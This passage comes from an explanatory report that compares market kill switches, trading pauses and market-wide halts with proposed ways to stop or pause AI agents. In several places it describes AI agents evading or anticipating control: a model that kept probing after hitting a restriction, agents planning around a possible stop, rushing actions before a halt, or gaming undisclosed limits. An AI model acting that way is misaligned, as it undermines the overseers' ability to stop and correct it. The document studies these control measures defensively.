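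Deciding to stop a system may take much longer than stopping it. SecurityWeek reports that high-priority alerts at OpenAI page the security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour is a long time for a fast fleet, and such a rule would have let Knight's router run for two-thirds as long as it did. But the rule is right to make pausing the default. OpenAI's staff have to justify letting the activity continue, whereas Knight's staff could ignore 97 emails and trading would still go ahead.

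OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes a safeguard for alerts that nobody answers. Under these guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The company had reason to tighten its procedures, because an earlier alert had failed to produce the expected stop, according to Olivier (2026) in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*.

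Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the research environments, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. Such pauses delay work and leave computers idle, but staff can save a training run and resume it later. An agent in the middle of a customer's work is harder to pause safely.

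### Stopping agents outside the laboratory

Ordinary companies seldom run the models their agents use, so they usually can't stop an agent by shutting down its model. Commercial kill switches for agents typically disable the agent's account or revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services, which is equivalent to cutting a trading program's connection. This may not take effect at once, because some services issue a temporary pass that stays valid until it expires, often for an hour or so.

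To stop an agent, the company also has to know that it exists. An employee may have connected one to a work email account without telling anybody, and agents can start other agents. A list of known agents with a stop button beside each would miss these. An exchange doesn't have to search for unknown trading programs, because a program can reach it only through a connection that a member has set up. The best substitute for a company is to deny credentials and model access by default to any agent that isn't registered.

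Stopping the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. A background program like those in Anthropic's job-queue experiment can keep running without further output from the model. The agent may also have scheduled a payment for the next morning or installed code on a live server. The operator therefore has to cut off the model, end the agent's programs, and cancel its scheduled actions.

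An exchange can cancel orders while they wait on its book to trade. Most of an agent's actions take effect immediately, which leaves nothing to cancel. An operator could create a similar chance to cancel by holding large payments, deletions and emails to outsiders for a minute or two, and discarding them if somebody presses the kill switch in that time. The delay would hardly matter for many office tasks, though it would be intolerable in a market.

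Automatic recovery systems can undo a deliberate stop because they may mistake it for a failure. Companies often run software under a supervising program that restarts anything that crashes, and a shared task list may hand a stopped agent's task to another agent. The operator needs to record the stop somewhere that every recovery system checks before it restarts the work. Control Room's design addresses part of this problem because a restarted job still needs permission to use the model, but the block might miss the job if it doesn't carry the old identifier.

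After the stop, somebody has to find out what the agent left unfinished. It may have moved half the records from one database to another, or promised a customer a refund it had not yet paid. The agent's notes are useful but may be wrong, just as Knight's router had the wrong figure for how much it had left to buy. The bank's list of payments and the email provider's list of sent messages serve as a drop copy, and the operator should be able to read them without going through the agent.

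Market rules offer no remedy for another difference between trading programs and agents. Knight's router kept trading because nobody stopped it, and it couldn't anticipate being stopped. A language model can read about the switch in its instructions or in the company's files, and can take a possible stop into account when it plans. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in at least one case at OpenAI, a model tended to keep probing its surroundings after it hit a restriction. The switch and the credentials that control it therefore belong, like the agent's limits, on a system the agent can't reach.

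Developers can also try to train models not to resist being shut down. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published for consultation in September 2026, would bar the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Such training could make a stop safer, for instance if the agent uses its last few seconds to save its work instead of trying to finish the task. But an operator usually presses the switch because an agent has not behaved as intended, and its training to accept shutdown may have failed too, so this training can't replace a switch that works without the agent's cooperation.

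The Bank of England is exploring kill switches that could halt trading if AI models malfunction, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In the United States, lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). If a law for agents follows the EU's trading rules, it will need to require more than a kill switch. RTS 6 also requires firms to know which program sent each order, to have alerts that arrive within seconds and to plan for the positions that remain after trading stops. Knight's staff lacked most of this when they needed to stop the router.

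## Pauses in a single stock or contract

A kill switch stops one firm's trading, but in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 no firm had an obvious reason to use one. Most of the programs involved seem to have worked as their owners intended, and prices collapsed because of their combined effect. A trading pause suits this kind of failure because it stops everyone from trading the stock or contract, whoever is at fault.

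### The flash crash

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The standard account is a joint report by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and tests parts of it against records of every trade.

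To protect its shareholdings against a fall, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when investors were already nervous. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Fast trading firms and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first. These firms make money by buying and reselling quickly, so they hold little at any moment. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. According to the joint report, fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds just before the pause but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves.

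This raised the trading volume, which set the pace of the selling program. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program was set to sell about 9,000 in the next. If the volume doubled because the same contracts had been traded twice, it was set to sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that longer-term investors as a whole had sold about 80,000 and bought about 50,000. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought some of the surplus futures cheaply and sold shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.

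At 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then paused the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and when few buyers are waiting, each one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic stopped matching orders if such a chain would have moved the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction.

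Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon rose. The selling program continued until 2:51, so the seller's exit can't explain the recovery. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, but we can't tell from a single event how many would have returned without it.

Individual stocks had no comparable pause, and some kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had returned to sensible levels by 3:08.

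### What remains disputed

The joint report treats the large sale as the trigger but doesn't name the seller. CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders priced to trade at once. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which do trade at once. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, gives suggestive evidence that the usual arbitrage between markets broke down, which would have left a large seller in the E-mini with only the buyers in that market. Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* finds that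 the division of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the fast firms' trading second by second with that of the three previous days, and found that the relationship between price changes and the firms' buying and selling didn't change during the crash. The firms didn't panic, but they didn't step in to absorb the sale either. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-mini that day, which may also have contributed to the crash.

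CME's Stop Logic triggered the pause by comparing a price with a limit, so it would have done the same whether the sellers were hedging, panicking or cheating.

### How limit up–limit down works

American exchanges introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010. Under the first rule, a stock paused if its price moved more than 10% from its highest or lowest price of the previous five minutes. By then, trades at bad prices had already happened. The replacement, called limit up–limit down, began in April 2013 and blocks trades outside a permitted band. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current version, which runs as follows:

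1. The system calculates a reference price, the average price of trades over the last five minutes. It keeps each reference for at least 30 seconds and replaces it only if the new average differs by 1% or more.
2. It sets a band above and below the reference. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band.
3. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper band, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
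4. If traders execute or cancel all the orders at the band within that time, normal trading continues.
5. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. Trading restarts with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference.

The width of the band depends on the stock:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1: S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, and heavily traded funds | Tier 2: most other stocks and funds |
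|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. At 10:30:00 a large sale uses up all the bids in the band, and the seller still has 2,000 shares on offer at $23.75. The best remaining bid is $23.50, which is below the band and so can't trade. If somebody buys the 2,000 shares by 10:30:15, the limit state ends and most investors never notice. If nobody buys them, trading stops until about 10:35:15.

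During the pause, sellers will accept $23.20 or more for 10,000 shares. Buyers will pay up to $23.40 for 4,000 shares and up to $23.20 for another 6,000. Only 4,000 shares could trade at $23.40, but all 10,000 can trade at $23.20, so the auction price is $23.20. The new band runs from $22.04 to $24.36. The stock has fallen by 7%, further than the original band allowed, but buyers had five minutes to decide whether they agreed with the price.

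The rule responds more to how fast a price moves than to how far. If a stock falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is about 2.5% above the current price, and the rule for updating the reference price can widen that gap by another 1%. The gap never reaches 5%, so the stock can lose almost 10% in ten minutes without a pause.

CME now uses several rules that cover different periods. Its "velocity logic" detects large moves within very short intervals, while its dynamic circuit breakers limit how far a contract may move within a longer window, usually an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. A pause in a futures contract also stops matching in the related options, as CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains, because an option is hard to price when the underlying contract isn't trading.

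### Do the pauses help?

One aim of limit up–limit down was to reduce "clearly erroneous" trades, which exchanges cancel afterwards because the price was plainly wrong. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), found no reduction compared with the period of the earlier 10% rule. Cancelled trades did fall in the first phase, when only Tier 1 stocks had bands, but they also fell in Tier 2, so the decline can't be credited to the bands. After the bands covered all stocks, cancellations were more frequent than under the old rule.

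This is weaker evidence against pauses than it may seem. The comparison is between two kinds of pause, so it doesn't show what would happen without pauses. The economists also had to count all cancelled trades, because their data didn't separate clearly erroneous ones from the rest.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, came closer to comparing a pause with no pause. They studied 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, under both rules. To estimate the effect of the pause itself, they compared these with similarly sharp price moves in the same stocks before June 2010, when no pause would have followed.

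Pauses tended to break price trends, and the orders traders entered during a pause were a good guide to the price afterwards. Some traders began to bet against the trend even before trading stopped, apparently because they knew a pause would protect them if the price kept moving. Orders also settled around a new price soon after a pause began. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that having the rule matters more than how long the pause lasts, which is consistent with CME's five-second pause in 2010.

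But volatility was higher than it would otherwise have been, both before a pause and for up to thirty minutes afterwards. The spread between the best bid and the best offer also widened, which made trading more expensive. The rise in volatility before the pause fits the supposed magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as prices near a known threshold. An earlier study by Brogaard and Roshak, which Hautsch and Horvath cite, found that pauses made extreme price moves smaller but made prices slower to reflect real news. Pauses therefore seem to limit the worst prices but make ordinary trading worse, so an unnecessary pause does harm with no benefit.

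### The wrong reference price

For the first few years, a large share of the pauses were unnecessary. There is no five-minute average when the market opens, so the system normally used the opening auction price as its reference. If a stock had no trade in the auction, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which could be far from any realistic price for a rarely traded stock.

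Suppose a small company's shares closed at $20 yesterday. At the opening, nobody has entered a serious order yet, and the quotes are a bid of $12 and an offer of $48, which puts the midpoint at $30. The price band is measured from that midpoint, so even with the doubled band of 20% that then applied to such stocks early in the day, the lowest permitted price is $24. Sellers would accept $20, but the rule holds their offers at $24, and nobody wants to buy at that price. After 15 seconds the stock pauses, although its price hasn't moved.

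Amendment 10 to the plan, which the SEC approved in 2016, made the previous day's closing price the first reference price for these stocks. In the example, this gives a sensible band around $20. *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, by the SEC economist Hughes, found that pauses fell by more than 75%. The amendment was very probably the main cause, because the decrease was largest in Tier 2 and in the first 30 minutes of the day, where the faulty reference prices would have done the most harm. A calmer market could also explain part of the fall.

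The amendment changed neither the width of the bands nor the length of the pause. Before it, someone who saw too many pauses might have widened the bands, which would have weakened protection for every stock and left many of the bad reference prices in place.

### 24 August 2015

The pauses caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after several days of falls. Trading in stocks and funds was paused 1,278 times that day. According to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange.

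A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than the shares it holds, they buy the fund and sell those shares. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly opening delayed trading on the New York Stock Exchange in nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Traders couldn't value the baskets reliably or sell the shares, so many stopped buying the funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's chair told a committee of investors that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

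The late openings can't be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq stock opened on schedule. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the pauses to a surge in trading just as buyers and sellers who normally offer prices withdrew. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and funds whose shares changed hands often were less likely to.

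The safeguards applied to each security separately, but the funds depended on many securities at once. Stopping one part of a connected system may be safe for that part but leave other parts without information they need.

### The rule in 2025

Limit up–limit down triggered 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 a day, up 22.5% from 2024. The LULD Plan Operating Committee also counted 97,195 limit states, 11.1% of which led to a pause. In the other 89% or so, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds, so the limit state, the least disruptive part of the system, handled most of the alarms.

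Smaller companies' stocks priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65% of the pauses. The roughly 1,000 large-company stocks in Tier 1 together had about two pauses every five trading days. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. It was also preparing new bands for overnight trading, which exchanges had scheduled to begin in December 2026.

The report doesn't estimate how many of the 10,763 pauses were false alarms. One possible test is whether the price returned to the old band afterwards. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return, which suggests that many pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. But this doesn't prove that those pauses were false alarms, since they may have helped prices recover by giving buyers time to arrive, as a pause seems to have done in 2010.

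### Slowing a group of AI agents

Unlike kill switches and cumulative limits, a local pause would not require anyone to trace each agent's actions to an operator. Limit up–limit down stops trading in a stock no matter who is selling it. The owner of a database or a booking service could likewise slow all the agents that use it, including those of unknown operators, while other services carry on.

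*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes circuit breakers of this kind with several levels. If agents together use too much of a shared resource, the system first limits how often they may act, then slows them further, and pauses everything only as a last resort. Suppose agents normally make 2,000 changes a minute to a company's stock records. At 4,000, the database might hold each agent to its usual rate. At 8,000, it might delay all changes for 15 seconds, while still letting agents read the records and cancel their own requests. It would pause all changes only if the surge continued. If agents behave at all like traders in a limit state, most surges would end before the last step.

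The choice of reference matters as much here as it does for stocks. If the database compared each minute's activity with that of the previous five, it would pause every weekday at nine o'clock, when the agents start work. The same hour on the same day of the previous week would be a better reference, much as yesterday's close is better than a meaningless midpoint. A new fleet has no history, so its operator could declare in advance how much activity to expect.

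Reid and colleagues also propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. They imagine shopping agents that all switch to an energy supplier when it cuts its price slightly. The supplier can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next supplier, which does the same. A delay would give suppliers and regulators time to respond.

However, giving every agent the same delay might only postpone the rush. If 10,000 agents each wait an hour, they still arrive together, and they act on a price that is an hour old. If each waits a random time of up to an hour, about 167 arrive per minute. The supplier can then change its price after the first few hundred arrive, and later agents can check the price again before they commit. The same rush can happen when a pause ends. An exchange gathers the waiting orders into one auction, but a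 database has no auction and would receive the whole backlog at once, so it should let agents back in gradually.

A pause also works in a market because it gives people with different views time to act on them. Some buy because they think the price is too low. Copies of one model, however, may repeat their decision when the pause ends, since they have the same information and tendencies. Somebody therefore has to use the pause to correct the false information, change the agents' instructions, or bring in a person or a different model to look at the problem.

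Operators would also have to decide how much to reveal about the limits. Reid and colleagues want the triggers for shared resources kept secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy might also reduce any magnet effect. But Hautsch and Horvath found that traders helped to steady prices because they knew a pause would protect them. A reasonable compromise would be to announce that limits exist and what happens when agents reach them, but not the exact numbers. Agents could still discover the numbers by trial and error, so the limits would have to work even if agents know them.

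### What could stand in for price

Price is an unusually good warning signal because it combines many people's judgements into one number, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can make money by correcting it. But monitoring price can still fail to detect trouble that AI agents cause. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a market in which one fake headline made AI agents sell everything they held. The market crashed in every run with 400 agents, but the limit up–limit down pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the headline. Automatic order freezes and loss limits outside the language model prevented the crash.

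Outside finance, an operator would have to choose among several less informative numbers:

| Number | What a sudden rise may reveal | A harmless cause of the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to one service | Agents stuck in a loop or competing for a resource | The start of the working day |
| Share of agents taking the same action | Copies repeating one mistake, or reacting to false news | A correct response to real news |
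| Failed or refused actions | A broken tool, or agents probing a restriction | A short outage at an outside supplier |
| Deletions, refunds and corrections | Bad decisions that have reached customers | A planned clean-up or a product recall |

Ordinary rate limits can miss many agents acting alike, so the share of agents taking the same action is probably the most useful measure to add. Reid and colleagues suggest measures of this kind as triggers. These measures need a baseline because copies of one model agree so often. If 60% of a fleet normally choose the same supplier, a limit of 50% would cause constant pauses, but a jump from 60% to 95% within a minute might justify a pause.

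Pausing a fleet only when two numbers rise together would cause fewer false alarms than relying on one. A rise in identical actions may be harmless, and so may a rise in corrections, but if all the agents begin to issue the same refund while staff are reversing earlier ones, something has probably gone wrong. Corrections often come late, though, because staff may take hours to notice a bad refund. A pause that depends on corrections would come too late to stop the first few thousand bad refunds.

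## Halts of the whole market

Pausing one stock does little when nearly every stock is falling for the same reason, so exchanges also have market-wide halts. American exchanges rarely need them. Between 1962 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell at least 7% below its previous close on only 16 days, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and FINRA formed the working group, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, to study the four halts of March 2020.

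### The American rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The official inquiry concluded that exchanges should plan halts in advance, because otherwise they would face "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure."

The SEC approved the first rule in 1988. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. The exchanges later raised the first threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5% when it set off the first halt, on 27 October 1997. The SEC's staff found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little evidence that the market had run short of buyers.

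In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. In 2012 they adopted the current thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, and replaced the Dow with the much broader S&P 500. If that index closed at 6,000 yesterday, trading stops today for 15 minutes at 5,580, for another 15 minutes at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after the first one there is no other market-wide halt unless the index falls 13%.

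From 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall stops trading. A 15-minute halt at 3:25 would end at 3:40, and some stocks might need another 15 minutes to reopen. That would leave traders only a few minutes to finish the day's business before the market closes at 4:00.

A central data system receives the value of the index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the system notifies the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Futures took longer to halt in March 2020 because CME's staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

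After the halt, each stock's main exchange reopens it with an auction, and the other exchanges wait for that auction to finish. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have restarted five minutes before the stocks, so traders entering the auctions have a recent price for the whole market.

### What a halt gives and what it costs

A halt gives traders time to find out why prices are falling. Brokers can work out which orders have traded and collect cash from customers whose losses exceed their deposits. Pension funds and other slow investors can decide whether shares are now cheap enough to buy, which they usually can't do in a few seconds.

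Halting the whole market hurts people who must trade or hedge. A bank that has sold put options, which pay out when the market falls, normally limits its losses by selling futures as the market drops. It can still do this when a single stock pauses, but a market-wide halt stops futures trading too. If the bank has $100 million of unhedged exposure and the market reopens 3% lower, it loses $3 million. A fund that needs cash for departing investors may sell whatever still trades, such as bonds or foreign shares, and so spread the fall to other markets.

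### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund must sell $50 million of shares by the end of the day. If a fall of 7% would stop trading for 15 minutes, the fund can probably wait, but if it would close the market until tomorrow, the fund has to sell now. Other funds have the same reason to hurry, and their sales push the index towards the threshold. This magnet effect should be strongest when the threshold is close and the halt is long.

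It is hard to prove that a halt threshold makes an index fall faster, because an index that reaches the threshold must already have been falling. A good test would have to show that the index fell faster than it would have without the threshold.

The American halt of October 1997 fits the theory. When trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow was less than three percentage points above the second threshold. Reaching that threshold at that hour would close the market for the day, and the Dow reached it 24 minutes later. The working group reports that many in the industry thought the closeness of the two thresholds may have added to the selling.

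China repeated this design in January 2016. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day. Later that year a group of SEC advisers cited evidence that selling in China had intensified near the 7% threshold, as people tried to trade before the market closed. China's currency was also weakening that week, so shares would probably have fallen without the rule, though perhaps more slowly.

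The same advisers wanted to raise the first American threshold from 7% to 10%. The exchanges kept it at 7%, and the pandemic tested it four times:

| Day in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

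The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group had no similar days without a halt to compare these with. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually least steady, so prices would have steadied somewhat anyway. The exchanges and trading firms in the group were also judging a system they had helped to build.

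The group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, reasoning that the index fell past 7% after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence about the first threshold, because a magnet effect would appear before a halt. On 16 March the index crossed 7% in one second, which left no time for a rush. The fall on 18 March is more informative because it was gradual. The index began to drop at around 10:45 and took two hours to reach 7%. The index came within one point of the second threshold, 13%, on 16 March and then turned back.

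### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI, the main share index, falls 8% below its previous close and stays there for a minute. A second halt follows at 15%, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day, as The Korea Times' *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026) explains. The one-minute condition prevents a halt over a momentary error in the index. Ordinary trading stops for half an hour in all, because after the 20 minutes the exchange collects orders for another 10 and matches them at a single price, according to Park's *Unprecedented Market Panic… KOSPI and KOSDAQ Trigger 'Circuit Breakers'* (2026).

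The KOSPI triggered six halts from 2000 to 2025 and nine between March and July 2026, followed by one on 15 October and another on 6 November. The November halt was almost certainly the eleventh of the year. 陈 and 孙 (2026), in *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, had already counted the October halt as the tenth, and 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, counted the November halt as the eleventh. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the November halt the tenth.

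Prices kept falling after some of these halts. On 4 March, the day of the first halt, the KOSPI closed down 12.06%, a bigger drop than after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Bloomingbit's *A ‘promised rebound’ within 30 days*. On 23 June it closed down 9.99%, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Suffers ‘Black Tuesday,’ Plunges 9.99%*.

On other days the index recovered part of its loss. It closed down 5.96% on 9 March (Financial News, *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes at 1,100*, 2026), a little over 5% on 26 June (Park, *KOSPI Plummets Over 5%, Falls Below 8,400 Mark*, 2026) and 4.9% on 7 July. It fell 7.57% on 15 October (윤, *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감⋯증시 동반 '패닉'*, 2026) and 6.02% on 6 November (Park, *Black Friday*, 2026).

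On five of these seven days, the index closed above the level that triggered the halt. This is weak evidence that the halts worked, because seven coin tosses would produce at least five heads about 23% of the time.

According to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), the KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of its first 12 halts, including a 9.6% rise after the 4 March halt. This pattern did not hold in July. The index fell another 5.4% the day after the 7 July halt, dropped more than 5% at one point the day after the 13 July halt, and triggered halts on both 28 and 29 July.

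On 8 July, 14 July and 23 November the index fell by around 5% or more at some point without the fall reaching 8%, which is some evidence against a strong magnet effect.

Borrowed money probably explains more of the falls. Financial News reports that five of the year's first seven halts came after the end of May, when leveraged funds tied to the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix began trading. Suppose such a fund promises twice a share's daily return and has $100 million of investors' money, so it needs $200 million of exposure to the share. If the share falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million. It then has $80 million of investors' money and needs only $160 million of exposure, but it still has $180 million, so it must sell $20 million. A halt can postpone this sale but can't remove the need for it. Brokers also sell customers' shares when the customers have borrowed too much against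 them.

In November the government acted on this second cause by suspending, until 31 January, a rule requiring brokers to hold collateral worth at least 140% of customers' loans, according to *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?* (Lee, 2026). This should reduce forced sales for a while, but it leaves brokers with more risk if prices keep falling. The threshold for the halt was still 8% on 6 November.

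Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which stops only program trading, for five minutes, after KOSPI futures move 5%. According to Im's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026), there had been 49 sidecars in 2026 by 23 September, compared with 26 in the whole of 2008. Market experts told Im that the rule, which dates from 2001, is out of date. One weakness is that a futures price alone can't be used to distinguish real disorder from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade. According to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026), trading stopped on 6 November three minutes after the opening, and the sidecar that might have helped to avoid this halt began at 9:34, just after trading resumed.

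### Why the results differed

The distance between the thresholds is the clearest difference:

| Rule | Fall that caused the first halt | Fall that closed the market for the day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | About 7% | Under 3 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8% | 20% | 12 points |

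When the gap was narrow, sellers who came back after the first halt had good reason to expect that the market would soon close, and it did. They could expect to keep trading if the gap was wide.

The shocks also differed. In March 2020 governments and central banks responded to the cause of the panic. On 17 March the S&P 500 rose 6%, after the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme and the White House supported payments to households. The last halt came the next day. In Korea new doubts about AI investment kept emerging, and two chipmakers have so much weight in the KOSPI that bad news about them could halt trading in every other company.

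### Stopping a whole population of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose similar halts for AI agents. They are concerned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. They would keep such agents in a controlled market of their own, with circuit breakers that respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group capturing an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The circuit breakers would first act locally, for example by raising charges or imposing rate limits for particular agents, and as a last resort would pause all non-essential activity.

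A stock exchange reopens after a fixed time, whether or not anybody has found the cause of the fall. Under the proposal of Tomašev and colleagues, full activity would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This is probably the better rule for copies of a faulty model, which may repeat the fault when restarted. But diagnosis can be slow (researchers still disagree about the flash crash), and people would be reluctant to order an open-ended stop. Restarting in stages would help, beginning with tasks unrelated to the suspected fault.

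Agents could also produce a magnet effect. An agent with 100 payments to make today might rush them through if it learned that a stop was likely, and its copies might do the same. If the number of transactions triggers the stop, the rush would cause it directly, whereas in a stock market buyers can absorb some of the extra sales. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of the monitoring secret from agents. Operators could also remove the reason to hurry by promising that delayed tasks will keep their place in the queue and that missed deadlines won't count. A payment company can easily accept today's payments tomorrow, though an exchange can't promise a seller the price from before the halt.

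In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden thought it unlikely that a person could approve every action an agent takes. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations, alongside other central banks, to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

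The existing market-wide halts would stop a crash caused by AI models, because only a fall in the index triggers them. A halt only for faulty models would require somebody to establish within minutes that models had caused the crash, and which ones. Stopping only the AI traders would also remove their offers to buy, which could deepen the fall. It would be safer to halt all trading when the index falls far enough, then use the pause to identify the faulty models and keep them out when trading resumes.

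### Authority, the trigger and the work left undone

OpenAI has shown that people can order a long stop inside one company. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access, which addresses the cause. The company could pause for eleven days because it controlled the models and its research could wait. Its central system for stopping jobs within 35 seconds also covers only its own research.

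Nobody has the authority to halt the agents of many companies at once. A developer could stop every copy of a model that it hosts, whoever the operator is, but it has no control over rival models or models that people have downloaded to their own machines. Payment networks and cloud providers could stop agents regardless of who made the model, but only those that use their services.

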